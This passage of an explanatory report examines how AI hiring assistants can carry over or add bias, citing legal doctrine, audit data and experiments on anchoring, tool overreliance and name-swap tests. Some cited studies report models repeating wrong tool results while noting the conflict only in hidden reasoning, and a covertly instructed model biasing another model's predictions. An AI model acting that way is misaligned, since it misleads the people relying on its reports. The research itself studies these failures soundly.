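Small gaps can therefore accumulate without any step looking bad. If three steps each have a ratio of 0.90, each passes the four-fifths rule, but the overall ratio is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.73, which fails. To keep the overall ratio at 0.80, three equal steps would each need a ratio of about 0.93. An employer that buys its scoring model and its assistant from different vendors could receive a reassuring report on each even though the combined process fails the rule.

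### Judging the parts as well as the total

A later step can instead offset a disparity from an earlier one. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut used a written test as the first step in choosing permanent supervisors for its welfare department. The test was passed by 26 of the 48 Black candidates (54%) and 206 of the 259 white candidates (80%). The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate was 0.68.

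The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates and 35 of the white candidates, or 23% and 14% of those who had taken the test. Among candidates who passed, Black candidates were about two and a half times as likely as white candidates to be promoted. Multiplying the ratios for the two steps, 0.68 for passing the test and 2.49 for promotion, gives an overall ratio of about 1.70 in favour of Black candidates. Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" defeated any claim about the test.

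The Court disagreed, five to four. It reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that promoting other Black employees did not help those the test had excluded. Connecticut could still defend the test as job-related. The dissenters replied that a disparate impact claim depends on comparing groups, so the result for the whole group should count.

The guidelines give agencies more freedom to look at the total first. The Labor Department's parallel text, which Chan Robles reproduces, lists situations in which agencies may still examine a component, including when courts have found that a requirement, such as a minimum height, is not job-related in similar circumstances. This policy covers which cases the agencies pursue, so it does not stop an excluded applicant from suing under *Teal*.

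Under *Teal*, an employer that uses an upstream model and an assistant cannot cure a discriminatory score cutoff by having the recruiter favour the affected group later. The people below the cutoff never reach the recruiter. Suppose the employer lowered the cutoff to 50, so that more of group B received summaries, but the recruiter still interviewed only those described as strong. The first step's ratio might improve while the interviews stayed just as unequal. Checking only the individual steps or only the final outcome can therefore miss a problem.

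Under Title VII, a disparity that no single step explains is harder to challenge because the plaintiff generally has to identify a particular practice. However, the statute treats a whole decision-making process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. In the labelling example, the practice might be the cut at 60, the wording rule or the recruiter's decision to interview only strong candidates. An employer that keeps the scores, labels and interview records can easily separate the effects of these steps. If the assistant writes free prose and the recruiter weighs it against a résumé, separating the assistant's effect from the recruiter's usually requires an experiment.

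The Office of Legal Counsel would make such claims even harder. It wants a "robust causality requirement" at every stage of a case, and it criticises the guidelines for making employers find the source of a disparity. Its standard for business necessity would also favour the employer in the example, since interviewing the people with the highest scores is easy to defend as rational.

### What a text made from a score can reveal

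A theorem from information theory limits what the assistant can add. Suppose an applicant's group G affects the score S, and the assistant writes its text T from the score alone. The data-processing inequality states that

I(G; T) ≤ I(G; S).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With two groups of equal size, a score carries 1 bit of information about group if it always reveals which group an applicant belongs to, and 0 bits if it is unrelated to group. The theorem means that text made only from the score cannot reveal more about group than the score does. If a recruiter relies only on the text, the same limit applies to the decision.

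In the labelling example, knowing whether someone scored at least 60 provides about 0.004 bits of information about their group. Knowing whether they were labelled "strong", labelled "adequate" or rejected provides 0.0146 bits, and knowing whether they got an interview provides 0.0144 bits. The interviews are consistent with the theorem because they provide slightly less information than the labels, but they are much more unequal than the cut at 60. That cut kept only a small part of the group difference in the scores, while the recruiter's rule kept almost all the difference that remained in the labels.

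The text can also make decisions less unequal. Suppose the assistant wrote "meets the requirements" for all 133 applicants who scored at least 60, and the recruiter chose 48 of them by lot. On average, about 25 people from group A and 23 from group B would get interviews, so the ratio would return to 0.90. But if high scores predicted good work, the employer would miss many of the strongest applicants, because only about 17 of the 48 top scorers would get an interview.

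The guarantee no longer holds when the assistant also reads the applicant's file, as most of the hiring assistants described earlier do. A résumé may mention a women's college or a long career break that had no effect on the score, and the assistant can include either in the summary. The theorem then limits the text only to what the score and the file together reveal, which may be far more than the score reveals alone. The theorem also doesn't protect against a biased score, since the text can pass on everything the score contains without exceeding the limit.

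### Ratios from real hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. Auditors calculate impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, they replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The law does not require a minimum ratio, such as four-fifths.

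Few employers appear to publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion in deciding whether it covers their tools. But the published ratios come from a small and probably unrepresentative group, so their average would be a poor guide to hiring tools in general.

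Eightfold researchers used a similar method in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*. They compared Eightfold's Match Score with nine language models on about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from the company's own bias audit data. They removed names and other identifying details from the résumés and asked each model to rate how well the candidate fitted the job. They counted ratings at or above a model's median as selections. They used the candidates' self-reported sex or race only to compare the results.

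The lowest ratio between racial groups was 0.957 for Eightfold's Match Score, while for the language models it ranged from 0.640 (o3-mini) to 0.809 (DeepSeek R1). When the researchers combined race and sex, every language model had at least one group below 0.8, while the lowest ratio for Match Score was 0.906. The gaps between men and women were generally smaller, and GPT-4o (0.997) and o3-mini (0.938) had higher ratios than Match Score (0.933).

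Because the models never saw the candidates' names, race or sex, the gaps must have come from the rest of the résumé. Some may reflect proxies, such as the years out of work that lowered scores, and others may reflect real differences in how well the candidates fitted the jobs. The ratios do not separate the two, which is one reason a low ratio is only the start of a legal case.

The size of the disparity also depends on which groups are compared. GPT-4o gave high ratings to 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates, 65.9% of Black candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates. The ratio of the Native American rate to the Asian rate is 0.774, the lowest of any pair, while the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.96. The lowest ratio has a margin of error of 0.071, so the true figure could be above or below 0.8.

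Eightfold has an interest in showing that its own model beats general-purpose ones, and the comparison favours it in some ways. Match Score had learned from hiring data, whereas the language models received only instructions and the files. Accuracy was judged by whether a candidate had advanced to an on-site interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters had seen the Match Scores when they made those decisions, the scores would have influenced the outcomes used to test them, which would inflate the product's accuracy but not its impact ratios. The language models are also old by late 2026, so their exact figures are a poor guide to how current models perform.

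A larger problem with both Eightfold's method and the city's is that they test a tool at the median, where about half of the candidates succeed. In Eightfold's data, between 60% and 70% of candidates in most groups had a Match Score at or above the median, because many candidates shared the same rating. An employer choosing ten of 200 applicants to interview would use a far higher cutoff.

The same difference in scores usually produces a lower ratio of pass rates at a higher cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The ratio is 0.88 at a cutoff that 65% of the higher-scoring group passes, but 0.69 at a cutoff that only 10% passes. A Match Score ratio of 0.957 at the median is therefore weak evidence about who would be among the few candidates an assistant calls outstanding.

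All of these ratios describe scores. Every applicant who reaches the assistant gets a summary, so summaries have no selection rate until someone acts on them. In the labelling example, the same summaries produce a ratio of 0.60 if the recruiter interviews only strong candidates and 0.90 if the recruiter also interviews adequate ones. But if the assistant uses a fixed label, an auditor can count how often each group receives it, and New York's rules treat the rate at which a tool assigns people a classification as a selection rate.

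When the assistant writes ordinary prose, an auditor can compare how warmly it describes each group, but a difference in warmth leads to a difference in interviews only if the recruiter responds to it. Group averages can also hide instability, where changing the name on an applicant's file changes the result but no group consistently gains.

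## How an assistant treats a score it is given

An assistant given a score and an applicant's file can use the score in at least four ways. It can repeat the score alongside the facts, accept it as the verdict and choose facts that support it, weigh it against the file, or question it. In an invented example, a woman applies to manage a payroll department. Her file shows six years of running payroll for a firm of 300 people, a software change she led that finished two months late, and two years out of work. The table shows how an assistant might summarise her file if her score were 85 out of 100, and if it were 55.

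| Use of the score | Score of 85 | Score of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats it | "Score: 85. Six years running payroll, led a software change, two years out of work." | "Score: 55. Six years running payroll, led a software change, two years out of work." |
| Takes it as the verdict | "Excellent match. Ran payroll for 300 people for six years and led a software change." | "Limited match. Two years out of work, and led a software change that finished late." |
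| Weighs it against the file | "Strong match. Six years of relevant work outweigh a late project and a two-year gap." | "Fair match. Six years of relevant work, but a late project and a two-year gap." |
| Questions it | "The score of 85 seems high given the late project and two years away. Check what raised it." | "The score of 55 seems low given six years of relevant work. Check what lowered it." |

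All eight summaries report the candidate's career accurately. A recruiter who reads "Limited match" cannot tell that a higher score would have produced "Excellent match" from the same file. Researchers can detect this effect by changing only the score and comparing the summaries, just as a name-swap test changes only the name.

If an applicant's score is 30 points lower because of a proxy such as her years out of work, an assistant that treats the score as a final judgment launders that penalty by passing it on to the human decision-maker without showing where it came from.

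### Stated trust and actual bets

An assistant may accept a score more readily if it treats algorithms as reliable sources. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared what models state about algorithms with how they act in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. In mid-2024 they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, including predicting employees' performance. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by between 5 points (Claude 3 Sonnet) and 31 points (Llama 3 70B).

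The models then had to act on evidence. In each of six tasks, such as predicting reoffending or heart disease, a model saw ten past predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the true outcomes. It had to bet $100 on which would get the next case right. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The human was more accurate in half of the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on the human half the time. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm in about 70% of trials on reoffending and on student performance. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the human in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

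Bo and colleagues' regression implies that the smaller models picked the better predictor about 78% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 31% of the time when it was the human. The larger models did so about 97% and 68% of the time. When both predictors were presented as algorithms in two of the tasks, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the difference.

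In January 2026 they repeated the experiments with six newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. The stated preference for humans had disappeared. Average ratings were nearly equal, and all six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than expected by chance. The bets had also become far more accurate. The new regression implies that even the smaller models picked the better predictor about 93% of the time when it was the human and 98% when it was the algorithm. The remaining tilt towards algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

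The rerun weakens the claim that language models favour algorithms regardless of the evidence. But the models in these experiments could check each predictor's track record. An assistant summarising an applicant usually sees one score and no information about how accurate earlier scores were, so a general preference for algorithms could matter more.

Asking an assistant how far it trusts a score is probably not a reliable way to learn how much weight it gives that score. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had GPT-4 merge two predictions into one and measured how close the result was to each. When both sources had made large errors, GPT-4 gave predictions labelled as human about 1.5 points less weight, on a scale of 100, than predictions from an unnamed source. The effect was small, but GPT-4's stated trust in the two sources did not differ significantly, so asking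 about trust would not have revealed it.

### How a prior score pulls a judgement

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Language models are also susceptible. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev the same shoplifting case many times, preceded by the total of two dice. Changing the total changed the average sentence that Jev's answers implied. Jev had answered nine trick questions correctly in all 500 attempts at each, so skill at avoiding tempting wrong answers did not prevent anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that irrelevant numbers generally shifted the answers of six open models, though by very different amounts.

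A score from an earlier evaluation is a more realistic anchor than a roll of dice. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models mark 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the models saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, the researchers also told them that the text was a revision and gave them an attempt number and a prior score, drawn at random from below the pass mark.

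The added information lowered the average mark by between 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, which could be chance, and 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. The prior score may not explain the whole drop, because the prompt changed in other ways too. Calling the text a revision without giving a score generally had a smaller effect.

The presence of a low score sometimes mattered more than its size. When GPT-4.1 marked one piece of creative writing, its probability of giving a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, whether the prior score was 1 or 3.9. On another text, its marks varied with the prior score. The researchers supplied only failing scores, so they did not test whether an 85 would improve a summary as much as a 55 would worsen it.

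Kapetanovic and colleagues also ran a test that closely resembles an upstream model passing its output to an assistant. An older language model had labelled marketing messages as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and people had checked its labels. GPT-4.1 then judged 222 messages that the older model had got wrong. It corrected 48 when it did not see the older model's label, but only 25 when it did. For another 219 messages, which the older model had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label and tried two ways of reducing its influence.

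| Instructions to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy without a label | Accuracy with a wrong label | Correct judgements that changed to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Reason step by step | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Ignore earlier judgements | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

The warning to ignore earlier judgements prevented the overall loss of accuracy here, but showing the label still reduced corrections of the first model's errors from 30% to 23%. The warning also did not reduce the effect of a prior score when GPT-4.1 marked one summary from 0 to 5. The prior score lowered the mark by 0.43 with the basic prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning.

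Changing the order of an assistant's steps may be more effective than warning it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had models compare pairs of summaries labelled, sometimes falsely, as written by a language model or an older system. In one version, the models first wrote notes citing the source text, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could not edit. This made their choices and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. An assistant could take notes on a résumé before receiving the score, although the score could still influence how it used the notes.

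Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out irrelevant prior scores. An employer that wants an assistant to explain a score cannot leave it out, and scores can also be useful. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that showing models graded examples reduced their average error on 55 essays from 13.4 points to 3.2. The models still ranked the essays no better than chance. In hiring, scores might likewise help an assistant match the employer's usual standards without helping it tell stronger candidates from weaker ones.

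### Wrong results that look normal

An assistant may also receive a score from a software tool it calls. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models a web search, a calculator program and a second language model that summarised documents, and replaced correct results with plausible wrong ones. The models repeated the wrong content in 68% of cases for searches, 40% for summaries and 36% for calculations. On questions they had answered correctly without the tool, they still repeated it 56% of the time for searches and 34% for calculations. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated about half of the wrong search results.

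Only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a wrong search result or calculation included a warning to the user. However, the reasoning of two Qwen models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the cases where they went on to give a wrong calculation. An assistant might similarly flag a problem with a score in its reasoning but leave it out of the summary.

The source of a result could also matter a great deal. Six models repeated wrong calculations 40% of the time when the program returned them, but only 2% when the user supplied the same figures. The source made little difference for document summaries. Telling the models to verify conflicting results reduced repetition from 40% to 30% for calculations and from 75% to 70% for searches. Labelling a search result as unreliable had about the same effect as this instruction did for searches.

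An unfair score is probably harder for a model to catch than a wrong sum, because the model can redo the sum but has no independent information about what an applicant's score should be. Yang and colleagues found that models accepted false claims more often when the claims were about papers published after the models' training data ended, which the models were less likely to have information about.

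A biased score also gives no sign that anything has failed. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, found that models treated a tool's explicit error message as a problem in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. They also reported problems in 27% of trials where nothing was wrong. Models designed to reason at length noticed failures about 9 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026), models misreported results in up to 45% of cases when a tool marked an unusable value "ok", but never when the tool marked it as an error.

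### When the supplied score is biased against a group

No published experiment appears to have given an assistant a score known to be biased against a group and then measured the effect on its text. Two studies come fairly close. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), researchers asked language models about loan applicants who differed only in credit score, from 500 to 850, and in whether the prompt called them Black or white. Confidence in approval was higher for Black applicants, especially at scores below 600, but the gap closed at around 650. The researchers gave both groups the same scores, so they did not test how the models would handle a biased score.

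*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one language model described patterns in school records and another used the description to predict which students would fail. When the researchers covertly told only the first model to favour female students in borderline cases, the gap in predicted mathematics failure rates shifted in favour of female students by 23 percentage points with Gemini 3 and 15 with Qwen 3.6+. The shift was at most 7 points with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, and with Claude it went slightly the other way. Biased text from one model can therefore influence another, but some models are much more susceptible than others.

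A longer version added a conventional statistical predictor and a third language model that settled disagreements. These additions reduced the average shift by 74% when only the model making the predictions had been told to favour female students. When all three language models had been told to, Gemini 3's shift was 37 points, almost double the sum of the three separate effects. Only two of the five models tested, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4, exceeded that sum in these mathematics results, although Wu and colleagues conclude that groups of models amplify bias beyond it. The statistical predictor helped because nobody had biased it, and a biased score in the same position could do harm.

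The anchoring results suggest what might happen with a biased score. Suppose the assistant's overall view of an applicant combines its own reading of the file, R, with the score, S, and gives the score a weight w between 0 and 1:

view = (1 − w)R + wS.

The gap between two groups' averages is then

gap in view = (1 − w) × gap in R + w × gap in S.

In the earlier employment example, men averaged 77.5 and women 72.5. If the assistant's own reading rated the groups equally and w was 0.4, the gap in its view would shrink from 5 points to 2. If its reading also marked women down by 5 points, perhaps because it too penalised career breaks, the gap would stay at 5. When both gaps favour the same group, this kind of averaging cannot produce a gap larger than the bigger of the two.

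An assistant that reacts abruptly to low scores, as GPT-4.1 did in the creative writing test, could produce a larger difference in how it treats women and men. In the employment example, half the women scored 70 and no man scored below 75. An assistant that wrote less favourably about everyone below 75 would do so for half the women and none of the men.

The test on marketing messages suggests that an assistant would leave most upstream errors in place. Suppose an upstream model wrongly rejects 20 of 100 qualified women and 10 of 100 qualified men who apply for a job. If an assistant that sees these rejections corrects 11% of them, the rate at which GPT-4.1 corrected wrong labels in the test, about 18 women and 9 men remain wrongly rejected. The correction rate for job applicants could be quite different, but if it is the same for both groups, twice as many women as men will still be wrongly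 rejected.

### Caveats that disappear from summaries

A score is an estimate, and a summary may leave out how uncertain it is. Suppose the payroll applicant's 55 has a margin of error of 12 points and the employer's cutoff is 60. Her true score could be on either side of the cutoff, but a recruiter who sees only "Limited match" can't tell. The omission may also affect groups unequally. If the upstream model learned from few records of one group, its scores for that group may be less certain, so leaving out the margins would hide more uncertainty about that group.

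The best measurements of lost caveats come from summaries of scientific research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broadened if the summary extended a result from particular participants to people in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did so in at most 20%. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion compared with experts' summaries of the same medical articles.

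Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made it more likely to draw broad conclusions when summarizing medical abstracts. Of 100 abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of the summaries when researchers simply asked for a summary and 80 when they told it to avoid inaccuracies. Reducing the randomness of the models' output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

In hiring, the equivalent would be turning "past employees with similar scores left sooner on average" into "this candidate is likely to leave soon". No one appears to have measured how often this happens in summaries of applicants, and the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old. Other research suggests the problem extends beyond science. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites findings that language models tend to favour decisive wording over hedging. In one of the studies it reviews, models' stated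 confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

Some caveats concern bias directly. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes the Wisconsin ruling that allows judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court required any presentence report containing a score to caution, among other things, that some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. If an assistant condensed such a report to "high risk of reoffending, with a history of similar conduct", the judge would see the risk rating without the warning about possible racial bias.

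## What assistants add when they summarise applicants

An assistant that reads an applicant's file can introduce a disparity that was not in the score. Researchers usually check for this with name-swap tests, some of which also change other signs of group membership, such as clubs or awards.

Suppose an assistant summarises 100 files twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. For ten of the files, a recruiter would interview the applicant under one name but not the other. If the man's name gets the interview in eight of those ten cases, the assistant has a directional bias, meaning a consistent advantage for one group. If each name gets the interview in five, the problem is instability. Men and women then get the same number of interviews, so the assistant would pass a check based on the four-fifths rule, but whether those ten applicants get an interview still depends on the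 name.

### Telling the effect of a name from ordinary noise

Nghiem and colleagues designed their audit of nearly a million summaries to detect both problems. They built 1,073 synthetic résumés covering 232 job titles, with realistic career histories and job descriptions copied word for word from a US Labor Department database. They paired each résumé with three real job postings and gave it eight names in turn, one for each combination of gender (male or female) and race or ethnicity (white, Black, Hispanic or Asian).

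Four models released in 2024 wrote the summaries: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Each summary had to contain exactly four sentences, and the first three could only restate tasks from the résumé. The fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job, so it contained the evaluative framing, the part of a summary that judges fit or quality. The models were instructed to leave out the applicant's name, although it appeared at the top of the résumé.

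Language models can give slightly different answers to the same input, even with deliberate randomness turned off, so a difference between two summaries does not prove that the name caused it. The researchers ran every version twice and measured noise as the differences between runs under the same name. For each model, they found the size of difference that only 5% of same-name pairs exceeded, then counted how often pairs with different names exceeded it. If names had no effect, about 5% of those pairs would exceed it too.

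The table shows the results for "agency", which software rated from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the fourth sentence presented the applicant as taking initiative. The last column gives the pair of name groups whose difference exceeded the noise level most often.

| Model | Difference that 5% of same-name pairs exceeded | Different-name pairs that exceeded it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.327 | 5.3% |
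| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.282 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.227 | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.169 | 9.6% |

Gemma's largest result came from comparing Asian men's names with white women's. The Asian man's version scored much higher for agency in 4.6% of cases and much lower in 5.0%, so the average difference was close to zero. This is instability with very little directional bias. A second measure, how subjective the wording was, showed a similar pattern.

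GPT-4o-mini's apparently reassuring result partly reflects more noise in its summaries. Two of its summaries under the same name differed in agency by 0.079 on average, while Gemma's differed by only about 0.048 when the name changed from an Asian man's to a white woman's. An applicant's summary could therefore vary more by chance with GPT-4o-mini than it would with Gemma if the name changed.

The first three sentences remained largely accurate under all eight names. An automatic fact-checker became less consistent by the third sentence, especially with GPT-4o-mini, where its confidence varied by 0.30 on average across the versions of a file. But when one of the researchers reread 50 third sentences that the checker had doubted, they judged 40 to be fair paraphrases and found invented claims in only three. The third sentence's vocabulary changed with the name at least as much as the fourth's,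 so the wording varied more than the facts did. Average positivity differed between name groups by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Even the largest differences in agency scores can be hard to interpret. In one example, Llama assessed the same résumé for a chief executive's job under different names. Under an Asian woman's name, the fourth sentence of its assessment mentioned the ability to direct staff, work with the board and communicate with stakeholders, and scored 0.08 for agency. Under a Black man's name, it mentioned staff management, organisational development and fiscal accountability, and scored 0.90. A recruiter might not find either version clearly better.

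The audit also leaves some doubt about why names mattered. Each racial group had a single surname (Schwartz, Washington, Vazquez or Yang), so switching between racial groups changed the whole name, while switching between a man and a woman of the same group changed only the first name. Large differences were more common between racial groups. Nghiem and colleagues attribute this to the demographic contrast, but some of the extra variation may have arisen because more of the text changed. Replacing one white man's name with another's would have been a useful comparison.

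### How the wording affected simulated decisions

To see whether these differences could affect hiring, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. No human recruiters took part. The two models judged 5,000 files, each in all eight versions, reading either the résumé, only the fourth sentence of the summary, or the whole summary. The main results use summaries by Gemma, whose fourth sentences varied most with the name.

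The researchers counted a rating of 6 or more as a pass and calculated how often two versions of the same file would get different decisions. Eight versions make 28 pairs, so if k versions pass, the share of pairs with different decisions is

k(8 − k)/28.

For example, if seven versions pass and one fails, the decisions differ in 7 of the 28 pairs, or 25%. If all eight get the same decision, the share is zero. The table gives the average share across files, and the percentage of files whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart.

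| What the judge read | Different decisions: GPT-4o-mini as judge | Different decisions: Gemma as judge | Ratings 2+ points apart: GPT-4o-mini as judge | Ratings 2+ points apart: Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Fourth sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The résumés included the applicants' names, and the judges favoured some groups over others. GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Hispanic women an average rating of 5.66 and white men 5.50. The gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated groups was about 0.17 points for résumés, 0.04 for the fourth sentence and 0.02 for the whole summary. A few differences in ratings of the fourth sentence were still statistically detectable, but tiny.

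Summaries therefore reduced the directional bias, probably because they hid the name. A judge who reads only the summary can favour a group only if the name affected the wording. The summaries also made almost everyone look better, raising GPT-4o-mini's average rating from about 5.6 to 7.0. An employer that introduced summaries but kept a cutoff of 6 would probably let through many more applicants from every group.

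Reading the fourth sentence alone was the only condition in which decisions changed more often than with the résumé for both judges. The whole summary, which a recruiter would normally receive, led to fewer changed decisions than the résumé with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and more with Gemma. The evaluative fourth sentence can still sway a judge that also has the facts. Among the tenth of files whose fourth sentences varied most in agency, GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed by two points or more in 15.2% of cases when it read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumés.

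Names also explain less of the instability than these figures suggest. In some files, changing the name caused an unusually large shift in the fourth sentence. In 72% to 88% of those files, depending on the model and measure, rerunning the model with the same name also caused an unusually large shift. The overlap would have been only about 20% if the two were unrelated. Changing a name therefore mostly disturbed summaries that were unstable even without a name change. This overlap is in the wording, not the simulated decisions, but the decision figures still include any changes that a rerun would have caused anyway.

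GPT-4o-mini's summaries support the same conclusion. Changing the name altered their fourth sentences barely more than rerunning the model did. Yet when GPT-4o-mini rated those sentences, its ratings were at least two points apart for 13.7% of files, almost the same as the 14.0% for Gemma's summaries. Most of those gaps probably came from noise.

Noise can still harm applicants. Nghiem and colleagues cite Creel and Hellman's (2022) argument that systematic but arbitrary exclusion is harmful even when it does not consistently disadvantage one group. Removing names from files would leave most of this noise in place, but rerunning the model could identify many of the unstable summaries without anyone having to know an applicant's race or sex.

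### Whether ranking or summarising adds more bias

Seshadri and colleagues tested both the ranking and the summarising of résumés and concluded that notable bias arises especially in ranking, which matters to employers that rank résumés before summarising them. The published paper reports that summaries differed more often when the researchers changed race than when they changed gender, while rankings were highly sensitive to both. Some figures differ between versions of the paper, and those given here come from an earlier one, *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* (Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025).

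The ranking models turned each résumé and job posting into a list of numbers and ranked the résumés by how closely their numbers matched the posting's. Separately, GPT-4o, Command-R and Mixtral 8x7B wrote summaries from the résumés alone. The researchers signalled race and gender through first names and, in some tests, through awards, clubs and volunteering.

The researchers measured each summary's reading ease, reading time, positivity, subjectivity and regard (how favourably the text portrays a person). A small study with human resources staff suggested that these measures were reasonable stand-ins for the staff's preferences. The researchers then tested whether changing the group signal changed the average for each measure. They called a statistically significant change an "invariance violation", because the summary should not have changed.

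Violations occurred in about 10% of the tests for race and 1% of those for gender. Mixtral had the highest rates, at 15.6% for race and 1.6% for gender. The overall figures are shares of statistical tests, although the paper's abstract describes them as shares of summaries. A violation means that the average summary changed detectably. It does not show how many summaries changed, or whether the change was large enough to affect a decision.

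Much of the larger effect in the ranking results is instability that has little to do with race or gender. Changing the race or gender signalled by a name pushed an average of 46% of top-five résumés out of the top five, but replacing a name with another from the same group had a similar effect. One model, mistral-embed, dropped 73% of its top-five résumés when the researchers replaced line breaks with spaces.

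The two figures also measure different things. The ranking figure counts every résumé that dropped out, even if the losses were spread evenly between groups, while the summary tests mainly detect consistent shifts in one direction. Checking whether each group was equally represented among the top résumés gives a closer comparison. The ranking models failed that check for an average of 3.7% of job postings. The figure rose to 30.7% when Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined the postings for each occupation, but they attribute the rise mainly to larger samples, which make small imbalances easier to detect.

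The evidence that ranking adds more directional bias is therefore weaker than the comparison of 46% with 10% suggests. Ranking may still do more harm, because dropping out of the top five can end an application, while a slightly less positive summary may not affect the decision.

The favoured group also depended on the ranking model. With one model, white women were the largest group among the top tenth of résumés for 37 of 77 postings, and Black men for three. With mistral-embed, white men were the largest group for 56 postings and white women for four. An employer that switched ranking models could therefore change which group benefits, even if it kept the same assistant.

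Other details in a résumé can strengthen the effect of a name. When the researchers changed the racial signals from white to Black, adding awards and activities that matched the name increased the share of top résumés that dropped out by 16.4 percentage points. The increase was only 2.9 points when they changed the signals from Black to white. Tests that change only names may miss this kind of bias.

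### Needs that disappear from care records

The strict four-sentence format may have helped to keep the facts stable in the hiring audit. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested summaries written without that format, using real records from a London local authority that described the needs of 617 older people. Llama 3 rewrote each record with the person's gender swapped, and Rickman removed pairs that did not match closely. Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries that could include gendered titles and pronouns such as "Mrs" and "she".

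Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women. An earlier version of Gemma than the one used in the hiring audit used 4.7% more physical health terms and 8.1% more mental health terms in summaries about men than in those about women. It described men's histories or needs as "complex" 167 times and women's 105 times, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were about men.

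Gemma also tended to begin women's summaries by describing the document. It would write that the text described Mrs Smith's care needs, while the man's summary stated that Mr Smith had care needs. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times in women's summaries and 2,726 times in men's. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "health complications".

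The problem was mainly omission. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the four models had invented a diagnosis. A care manager who checked every statement in the woman's summary against her record would find no error, because the summary left out how serious her condition was.

Gemma's summaries of women scored as more positive than its summaries of men on two measures of sentiment. A more positive summary would normally help a job applicant, but in social care, where services depend on need, it could lead to less support. An auditor therefore has to know what the decision-maker is looking for before treating positive wording as an advantage.

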